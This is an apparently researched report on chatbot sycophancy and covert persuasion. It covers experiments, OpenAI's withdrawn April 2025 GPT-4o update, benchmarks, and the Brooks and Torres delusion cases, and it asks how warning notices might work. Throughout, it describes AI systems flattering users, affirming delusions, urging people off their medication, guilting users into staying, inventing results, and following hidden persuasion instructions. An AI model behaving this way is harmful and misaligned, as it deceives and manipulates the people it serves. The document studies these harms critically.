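Covert persuasion failed largely because it seldom happened, but also because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is a weak form of argument. Even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic. Among people who did receive the argument because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

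Compared with people who had the normal chatbot, these users were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation were far more likely to notice the attempt, yet their views shifted ten times as much, so recognising that a machine is trying to persuade you evidently doesn't make you immune.

This result somewhat eases the fear that a company could quietly shift an electorate by editing a chatbot's instructions. But the researchers chose a restrained instruction, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or slant the sources it draws on. A shift of one point, if real, could decide a close election. The experiment compared two ways of persuading people and didn't test a notice, since nobody told the participants what the chatbot was for.

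### Telling people what the system is trying to do

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a language model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%) and didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI.

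That is a much bigger effect than identity notices have had on persuasion. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the model would argue for, as a full disclosure of purpose would require. This made no detectable difference beyond the general warning. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but most of the protection seems to have come from putting people on guard. It is doubtful that the protection would last, because participants read the warning once, just before talking, and users would soon get used to a line above every chat.

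Warnings can also make people less likely to believe a machine when it is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT was told to be truthful and tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. When people first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, the conversation changed their minds 28% less, and the share who abandoned the mistaken belief altogether fell from 34% to 22%. People who read the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back.

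Alert citizens ought to argue back, but in this experiment doing so left more people with a mistaken belief. The direction of the bias mattered here, since a vaguer message, that models have biases which developers try to correct, weakened the persuasion less. Taken with Orchinik and Rand's result, this suggests that telling people "it will argue for X" adds little, whereas telling them "it is on the other side" triggers party loyalty. A purpose notice that named a political camp could easily make people worse at telling good advice from bad.

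### Who the system serves

Whether people need to know what a system is or whom it serves depends on how they encounter it. Someone who answers the phone or reads a forum reply first needs to know that a machine is speaking, because otherwise they will misread everything else it says, including claims about its own life. But they also need to know whom it serves. An "AI-generated" label on the Zurich comments would not have told Reddit users that a research team was trying to change their minds and measuring the result.

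People who open a chatbot themselves usually lack information about its purpose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. These tactics made people stay longer. A pop-up saying "this app tries to keep you talking" would explain why the companion is pleading with them, but one repeating that the companion is software would not.

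An assistant's purpose is much harder to put into a notice than its identity, though. A company can truthfully say that its assistant exists to help users and to earn money, but neither statement helps a user decide whether to trust the next reply. A workable duty would have to be narrower. It could require a company to disclose any instruction that tells the assistant to favour a particular product, party or policy, or to discourage users from leaving. The company knows whether it has written such an instruction. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the text worth disclosing was a single paragraph.

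Companies with the most to disclose would have the strongest incentive not to, so someone would need to check. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion must show up in a chatbot's output, and that outside auditors could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and looking for a change. This is more promising than relying on users to notice. Such audits would work less well for a tendency that nobody wrote down, such as agreeing with users because of training, since there would be no instruction to disclose and perhaps no sudden change to find.

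## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the problem of measuring sycophancy

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered and encouraged its users far more than the company had intended. OpenAI had not instructed the model to do this and had not tested for it. The company withdrew the update within days and published two fairly candid accounts of what had gone wrong. They show that a company willing to disclose a tendency can still be unable to do so.

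### What changed in training, and what the tests missed

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides praising people, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew" (Bloomberg, cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*). By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

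OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second is more specific. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

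Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial with a small number of ordinary users. The results looked good, but none of the tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

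The user trial was particularly misleading because it relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, all of which flattery can raise. A company that judges its chatbot this way may record growing sycophancy as an improvement.

If a law had required OpenAI to warn users about sycophancy on 24 April, the company would have had no sycophancy test results to report. It could honestly have given no notice, or a vague one that applied equally to the old version, and neither would have told users that their chatbot had changed. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to explain known limitations when it announces an update. The last promise is close to a voluntary sycophancy notice, but OpenAI can disclose only the limitations its tests find.

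### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

The easiest kind of sycophancy to measure is giving in on facts. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, put a question to a model and then respond to its answer in one of two ways. If the answer was right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" If it was wrong, the user supplies a reference note containing relevant evidence. This gives two rates:

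$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{correct answers dropped under pressure}}{\text{correct first answers}} \qquad R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{wrong first answers}}$$

A good adviser has a low first rate and a high second one. Four small open models scored as follows, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after evidence |
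|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

Results varied widely around the averages. Gemma gave in on 20% of the mathematics problems it had got right, but on 96% of the fact-checking questions.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, which often made them worse at accepting evidence. On the fact-checking questions, training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1 yielded to pressure by 33 points, but also lowered the rate at which it updated on evidence by about 50 points. Training the models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, but each of the four models had at least one set of questions on which the two rates did not both improve.

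Current commercial models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models by having either the user or an apparently trustworthy source, such as a textbook, contradict their answers to factual questions. The contradiction was correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and the trustworthy source's answer in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of Opus 5's resistance to users may therefore be a general reluctance to change its answers, which the user figure alone would not show.

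The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that models agree in order to please the reader. A user's false belief swayed models about as much when they were told that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models give too much weight to unsupported claims in general. Their evidence concerns factual questions, though, and may not apply to praise or personal advice.

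Many published scores don't reflect this distinction. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most studies report a single "flip rate", the share of answers that a model changes. *BeliefScope* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks don't vary evidence and pressure independently, so they can't separate the effects of the two. A notice that quoted a flip rate would give developers a reason to build models that never change their answers.

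### Taking the user's side

No answer key exists for the question of whether someone was right to be angry with their sister. Researchers therefore compare a chatbot's verdicts with those of people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. They measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

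| Material | Number | How often people endorsed the user | Average for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | no figure given | 47% |

The "48% more" appears to mean percentage points, since the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39%. The zero in the second row follows from how the researchers picked the posts. For the first and third rows, they counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. The median model gave such a verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so a typical model endorsed roughly one in ten of all the statements outright, which is still troubling but far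 less than half.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by some of the same researchers, counts some of those hedged replies as sycophancy. It scores models on how much more often than people they validate the user's feelings, avoid giving direct guidance, and accept the user's account of the situation without question. On general requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of cases and people in 22%.

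A model that sides with someone Reddit has condemned might just have different morals from Reddit. *ELEPHANT* controls for this by presenting disputes from both sides. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. A model with any consistent moral standard should not clear both people. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of disputes. The rate was 15% for the tested versions of Claude and Gemini, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the smallest Llama.

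This is probably the best available test of flattery about personal conduct, because nobody has to decide who was right. But a machine wrote half the stories, and the models had to answer with a one-word verdict, which real users seldom ask for. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

A model's sycophancy ranking depends heavily on the measure. GPT-5 did well on the two-sided disputes and gave more direct guidance than any other model tested. But when users made unfounded assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", it left those assumptions unchallenged about 95% of the time, more often than any other model. Gemini was the least sycophantic model overall in *ELEPHANT*, but it was more sycophantic than GPT-4o on an earlier benchmark of factual agreement.

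### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (plus or minus about 0.25). The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

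People still rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The replies swayed them with no detectable difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written them, so an interaction notice would probably not help here.

These experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the benefits of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different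 outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that sycophancy does harm partly because users don't receive honest criticism.

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly examined how sycophantic chatbots affect people's other relationships. In one study, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make that person understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough.

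By the end of a three-week trial with another 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and nobody knows whether the gap would grow or fade over a year. The researchers found no significant effect on how well people felt others understood them.

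Another result suggests that disclosure may not steer people towards franker chatbots. When 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of a chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them best, not that its advice was better.

### The same claim, put differently

How sycophantic a model appears also depends on whether the user asks a question or makes a statement. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements with the same content. "Was I right to be angry with my sister?" might become "I believe I was right to be angry with my sister" or the same statement beginning with "I am convinced". They gave the messages to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had other models grade the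 replies.

*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its own study, reports that questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The score rose with the user's certainty, so the users who most need someone to disagree are the most likely to hear agreement. The score was also higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

A company that tested its model only with neutral questions could therefore truthfully report a sycophancy rate near zero. The choice of grading model also affected scores more than the topic or the chatbot being graded did. Any published rate would have to come with the wording of the test messages and the name of the grading model.

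The study also found that having the model rephrase a statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than instructing it not to be sycophantic. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such an instruction can increase sycophancy. Providers can add the rephrasing step themselves, and unlike a notice, it requires nothing of the user.

### Scores that developers publish

Some developers now publish results, though each uses its own test. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the index site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists sycophancy among the "concerning propensities" the company measures. Gizmodo reports that Grok 4.1 scored 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the mode, up from 0.07 for the previous model. xAI therefore disclosed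 that sycophancy had roughly tripled, but in a technical document that few of its users would open. Its later cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 also cover sycophancy.

Anthropic has measured sycophancy in real conversations. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), the company sampled a million chats, found that about 6% sought personal guidance, and used a model to check those for excessive validation or praise. It appeared in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% where users had pushed back against Claude's first answer. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, and reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a deliberately difficult test of relationship guidance.

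An honest notice about the same chatbot could include any of these percentages. It could also include a much smaller one, about half a percent of all conversations (9% of 6%).

A drop in measured sycophancy can also come with other problems. Anthropic says that sycophancy "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, rose slightly. Sonnet 5 also adopted users' answers 78% of the time in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's factual test. Both results can be right, because Anthropic compared two generations of Claude, while the factual test measured a single behaviour.

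### Drafting a sycophancy notice

Suppose a regulator wants a short line above the chat window. The two-sided disputes offer the firmest basis for one, because the result is a plain fact about the product. With GPT-5's score filled in, the notice might read:

> In 22 out of 100 test cases, this assistant told both people in the same dispute that they were not at fault. It may take your side when you are wrong.

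The regulator must then decide which models need the notice. If the threshold were 20%, nine of the 11 models in *ELEPHANT* would carry it. At 50%, only six would, all of them open-weight models, and none of the commercial chatbots tested would. The research gives no basis for choosing a threshold, since nobody has shown that harm begins at a particular rate. For a score near 20%, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way, so models on opposite sides of the threshold could be equally sycophantic. Publishing every model's score avoids the need for an arbitrary threshold. The regulator should also require a score for accepting good evidence, so that a developer can't improve its results by making the model obstinate.

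A developer testing its own model has the access and the conversation data, but it also has reasons to prefer favourable wording and a lenient grader. Outsiders can send standard prompts to a model, but they can't easily reproduce the effect of months of chats stored in its memory. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require behavioural audits before release. One audit per model wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and the April one changed the model's behaviour in two days. A workable rule would require developers to run a fixed test at every significant update and let an independent body repeat it with unpublished prompts, which developers couldn't train on.

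### Warning about a model or about a conversation

A warning about the current conversation would be more useful than a score for the whole model, and Anthropic's study shows that software can at least try to judge whether a chat is sycophantic. But mistakes would be common. Suppose a detector caught 80% of sycophantic guidance chats and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If 9% of chats were sycophantic, the overall rate Anthropic found, the detector would flag about seven sycophantic chats and nine sound ones in every hundred. It would also have to read everyone's private conversations. And a provider that can detect a sycophantic reply before showing it could usually replace it, which would serve the user better than adding a warning.

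Tying the notice to the situation avoids most of this. Software can recognise fairly reliably that a user is describing a quarrel with someone who isn't there, and it needn't judge whether the reply is flattery. The notice could then say:

> This assistant has heard only your side. To check its advice, describe the dispute again as the other person would.

This is true of every such conversation, whatever the model's score, and it gives the user something to do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found that some Reddit users already test ChatGPT by pretending to be someone else. Others ask a different chatbot the same question or propose a plan they know is bad. Most people probably won't go to that trouble in the middle of a family argument. Experiments are needed to find out whether any such warning protects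 the people who read it.

### If every product must carry it

A compulsory banner on all chatbots would spare regulators from having to set a threshold for sycophancy, but users would learn to ignore it. It also wouldn't help them choose a chatbot, because a developer would have to display the same words whether it had halved its model's sycophancy or doubled it.

A universal warning would also reach people who want support and know they are getting it. Noshin and colleagues describe users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation who deliberately seek affirming replies, and in some of those cases the affirmation may be appropriate. The researchers also found people who felt addicted to ChatGPT's validation or blamed it for worsening their health anxiety, so some users may benefit from a warning. But a banner implying that all support is suspect could deter people from using a chatbot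 that is helping them.

Some customers may treat a high published sycophancy score as a recommendation, since more than half of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying the alternatives. Scores would be most useful to regulators, journalists and businesses choosing a model for their staff or patients. If lawmakers restrict sycophancy itself, as New York has done for chatbots used by minors, they could also use the scores to check compliance.

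## A mathematical model of users who know their chatbot may flatter them

In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, two ChatGPT users became convinced of things that weren't true. Both came to doubt what the chatbot was telling them but kept talking to it. Kartik Chandra and three colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to work out how much such doubts should help. In their simulations, even some users who know that a chatbot may flatter them become almost certain of a falsehood. The model is still much more favourable to warnings than press reports of this result suggest.

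### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi. He spent 300 hours talking to it over the next 21 days and came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. He hadn't finished high school and found the discovery hard to believe, so he asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI.

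Every one of those conversations carried the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A reader would reasonably expect mistakes both for and against their own view, so the warning gave Brooks no reason to expect errors that kept favouring his theory.

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the theory that we live in a computer simulation (The Star, *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling*, 2025). At first he didn't know that it tended to flatter its users, according to a New York Times passage quoted by Gruber (2025). On its advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine, and cut off friends and family. He eventually became suspicious and the chatbot "confessed" (Ha, *Spiraling with ChatGPT*, 2025), but he kept using it.

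Gruber objects that none of this shows ChatGPT caused Torres's delusion. Torres raised the simulation idea himself, and Gruber takes his prescriptions as a sign that he was already unwell. Torres and his mother say he had no history of mental illness that might explain it. Brooks's case is disputed too. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, while his own therapist did not think he was psychotic. Two cases aren't enough to settle the question, but a model can at least show whether flattery could mislead someone who reasons soundly.

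### One round of conversation

Chandra and colleagues' paper is called *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which fixes exactly how far each piece of evidence should move them. The user in the model is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which is the truth, or dangerous, which is false. She starts at 50% on each, and every round goes as follows:

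1. She voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot looks up two facts. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The bot replies with a fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if the bot has to make it up.
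4. She updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Let $\pi$ be the share of the bot's replies that are sycophantic. The bot only agrees with whatever the user said last and has no plan to convince her of anything. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. A spiral is "catastrophic" if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood at some point within 100 rounds.

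### How agreement adds up

The first simulated user is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. The paper relies on simulation here, but its settings are simple enough to work out several results by hand. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not in the paper.

A fact that points towards the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (3/5 against 2/5). Each such reply therefore multiplies the naive user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, and each reply pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. After $m$ replies for the falsehood and $n$ for the truth,

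$$\text{odds on the falsehood} = 1.5^{\,m-n}$$

Her confidence in the falsehood reaches 98.9% when the bot has given eleven more replies for it than for the truth, and 99.2% when that lead grows to twelve. With an impartial bot, the chance that the lead ever reaches twelve is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%.

The same arithmetic rules out the claim in 張 (2026), *2026迎合的算法AI如何將理性人推入妄想螺旋*, that a bot with $\pi$ at 0.8 will very probably bring a rational user to 99% false confidence within 10 rounds. Even ten validating replies in a row would leave her at 98.3%.

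Sycophancy makes the twelve much easier to reach because each reply affects what she says next. If she happens to voice the falsehood first and the bot agrees, her belief rises to 60% and she is more likely to voice it again. When the bot is always sycophantic and can invent facts, a user who starts this way ends up certain of the falsehood about three times in four. If the bot flatters in half its replies, a naive user still has roughly a 30% chance of a catastrophic spiral, whatever she says first.

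Suppose instead that the bot may report only true facts but always picks the more agreeable of the two. If she voices the falsehood, the bot can support it unless both facts point to the truth, so it does so with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she voices the truth, she hears support for the falsehood only when both facts point that way, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. When her belief in the falsehood is $p$, the chance that the next reply supports it is

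$$0.64p + 0.16(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48p$$

At even odds, this probability is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. It passes 50% once $p$ is above about 71%, and she then tends to drift towards the falsehood even though everything the bot tells her is true. Three more misleading replies than other replies are enough to push $p$ past that threshold. About 15% of naive users would reach a $p$ of 99%.

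Real people seem to be misled in a similar way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also traces the harm to a user who wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are an unbiased sample. In its experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who got random even numbers, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those using GPT-5.1 with no special instructions on choosing examples. The GPT-5.1 group also became 5.4 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while the group given random even numbers became 56.8 points less confident.

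People whose chatbot was told to praise them enthusiastically did no worse than those using the ordinary one (11.8% found the rule), so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the compliments. However, the puzzle was short and had no stakes, and more people dropped out of the random group than any other.

### Four simulated conditions

Chandra and colleagues then changed the bot, the user, or both. The "informed" user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. She first treats every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, then revises her estimate as the conversation goes on.

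| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Bot that can invent facts | Catastrophic spirals rise from almost none to 50% as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1 | Far fewer, but more than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Bot limited to true facts | Fewer than with invented facts, but still rising with $\pi$ | Fewer than for the naive user, but more than with an impartial bot when $\pi$ is 0.2 or higher |

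For comparison, they tested a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too, but naive users had significantly more of them with the sycophantic bot at every $\pi$ above zero.

In the top right-hand cell, the informed user's risk falls again once $\pi$ reaches 0.6, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. An impartial bot agrees with an undecided user about half the time, so the chance of it agreeing ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. A user who sees ten agreements in a row can infer that the bot is flattering her and discount its replies. If $\pi$ is only 0.2, the bot agrees about 60% of the time, and she can't reliably distinguish that from 50% after ten replies.

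Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50–70% in leading models, although such figures depend heavily on the test. A company that cut the rate from 70% to 30% would help naive users a great deal, but informed users would find the remaining flattery harder to detect.

The informed user does worse with the factual bot than with the one that invents things. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is harder to detect statistically. Her first exchange also shows a simpler reason. If she voices the falsehood and a bot that can invent facts agrees, she multiplies her odds that it is true by only 8/7, or about 1.14, because a flatterer would have agreed whatever the facts were. If she knows the bot reports only true facts, she correctly multiplies them by about 1.38, nearly as much as the naive user's 1.5, because a supporting fact must at least exist.

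If the inventing bot contradicts her, she gives the reply the full 1.5, because flattery can't explain it. An ideal sycophancy notice would likewise make people discount chatbots' agreement but not their corrections.

### The informed user's risk has a ceiling

There is a simple check on how bad things can get for the informed user, which the paper doesn't make. Suppose her picture of how the bot behaves is right, apart from not knowing $\pi$, and she starts at even odds. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory from 1939, then gives

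$$P(\text{she ever reaches 99\% confidence in the falsehood}) \le \frac{1}{99}$$

This is an average over the values of $\pi$ she thought possible. Her odds on the falsehood behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. Given everything said so far, their expected value after the next reply equals their current value. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching $99. This limit does not apply to the naive user, because the chatbot agrees with her more often than she expects.

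The risk can exceed 1/99 at some values of $\pi$ if it is lower at others. But even if only bots with $\pi$ below 0.5 posed any risk, the average risk among those bots couldn't exceed about 2%. The overall ceiling also depends on her initial belief. It is about 4% for someone already 80% sure of the falsehood, which matters for people like Torres who have the idea before they talk to the chatbot.

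The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread. The user who spirals easily updates her beliefs ideally, but she starts with complete and mistaken trust in the source. A sycophancy notice is meant to correct that mistake, and in the model, correcting it removes most of the danger. Rijo (2026), in *Always-sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, wrote that neither factual limits nor warnings "close the gap", which is true but gives little idea of how much of the gap a warning closes. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a very small increase can be statistically significant.

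Chandra and colleagues say that informing users is valuable but does not fully solve the problem. They also say that small increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. This is a good reason to reduce sycophancy as well as warn about it. But the simulated rates can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users would be affected, because they depend on settings the researchers chose arbitrarily.

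張 sees the result as a case of what economists call Bayesian persuasion. For example, a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows that the evidence is selective. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so a perfectly rational judge convicts all 60.

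The comparison fits the factual bot, which also misleads by selection. But the prosecutor succeeds because the judge acts on so little certainty. If the judge required 99%, the prosecutor could convict at most 30 guilty people and, on average, about 0.3 innocent ones. The same logic gives the ceiling of 1/99. Informed users are therefore much easier to mislead when they decide on a slight balance of evidence, such as whether to send an angry message to a sister, than when they need to be nearly certain of a belief.

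### What the model leaves out

The model's informed user knows much more than any banner could tell her. She knows how the bot chooses its replies, tracks how often it agrees, and updates two estimates at once without error. Brooks asked the chatbot about his doubts more than 50 times, but when a bot agrees with people, its own answers are poor evidence of whether it is doing so. A notice would have to explain at least that, and real users may read it and carry on as before.

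The model also keeps $\pi$ fixed throughout a conversation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read Brooks's transcript, told The New York Times that ChatGPT was fairly accurate at first and became flattering later. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports small tests in which several chatbots pushed back on a simulated user's delusion when prompted to be honest, then drifted back to affirming it within a few turns. An informed user who assumed $\pi$ was constant would take the pushback as a sign of independence and trust the bot more just as it started agreeing again.

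Any single reply in the model can also shift the user's beliefs only so far. But ChatGPT told Brooks that its simulations had broken standard encryption, which would have been overwhelming evidence if it had been true. DT Next quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the work, as saying that language models often "just cheat" when asked for code to verify something. Brooks couldn't tell that the result was invented, and knowing that a chatbot flatters people doesn't give them the expertise to recognise this.

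The model also makes things look worse than they are in one respect, because its user hears from nobody but the bot for 100 rounds. Brooks wrote to experts and was puzzled when they didn't reply, so he described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being real at close to zero. But when the Times gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the original conversation and asked them to continue it, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had helped because Brooks started again from the beginning, so asking another chatbot is useful only if people don't paste in the old chat.

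*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds both outside evidence and the user's liking for flattery. In its model, the strength of sycophancy is how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user welcomes the echo. Below a threshold, an evenly balanced user is sceptical enough for her conviction to subside. Above it, her conviction sustains itself, and only strong outside evidence can reverse it. Halving the user's liking for flattery therefore weakens sycophancy as much as halving the assistant's echo.

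Ghosh and colleagues reach this seemingly encouraging result for notices by assuming that an informed user has almost no appetite for flattery, but many people enjoy flattery even when they recognize it. They also propose a test similar to retelling a quarrel from the other side. The user opens several separate chats, leans slightly in a different direction in each, and checks whether the assistant agrees each time.

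Information from outside the chat has broken at least one delusion. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James believed he had to rescue his chatbot. A few paragraphs into the Times article about Brooks, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." The article described in detail how someone else had made the same mistake, which is much more information than a one-line notice under a chat window gives. This is one case, and many others may have read the same article and decided that their own chatbot was different.

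## An experiment with sycophancy warnings

In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user who knows that a chatbot may flatter her gives less weight to its agreement and mostly avoids harm. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a June 2026 experiment, tested a warning of this kind on real people. Those who saw it thought less of the chatbot, but the warning hardly changed how they viewed their own quarrel. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, who led the experiment, had each led an earlier study of how flattering advice affects people.

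### One chatbot under four conditions

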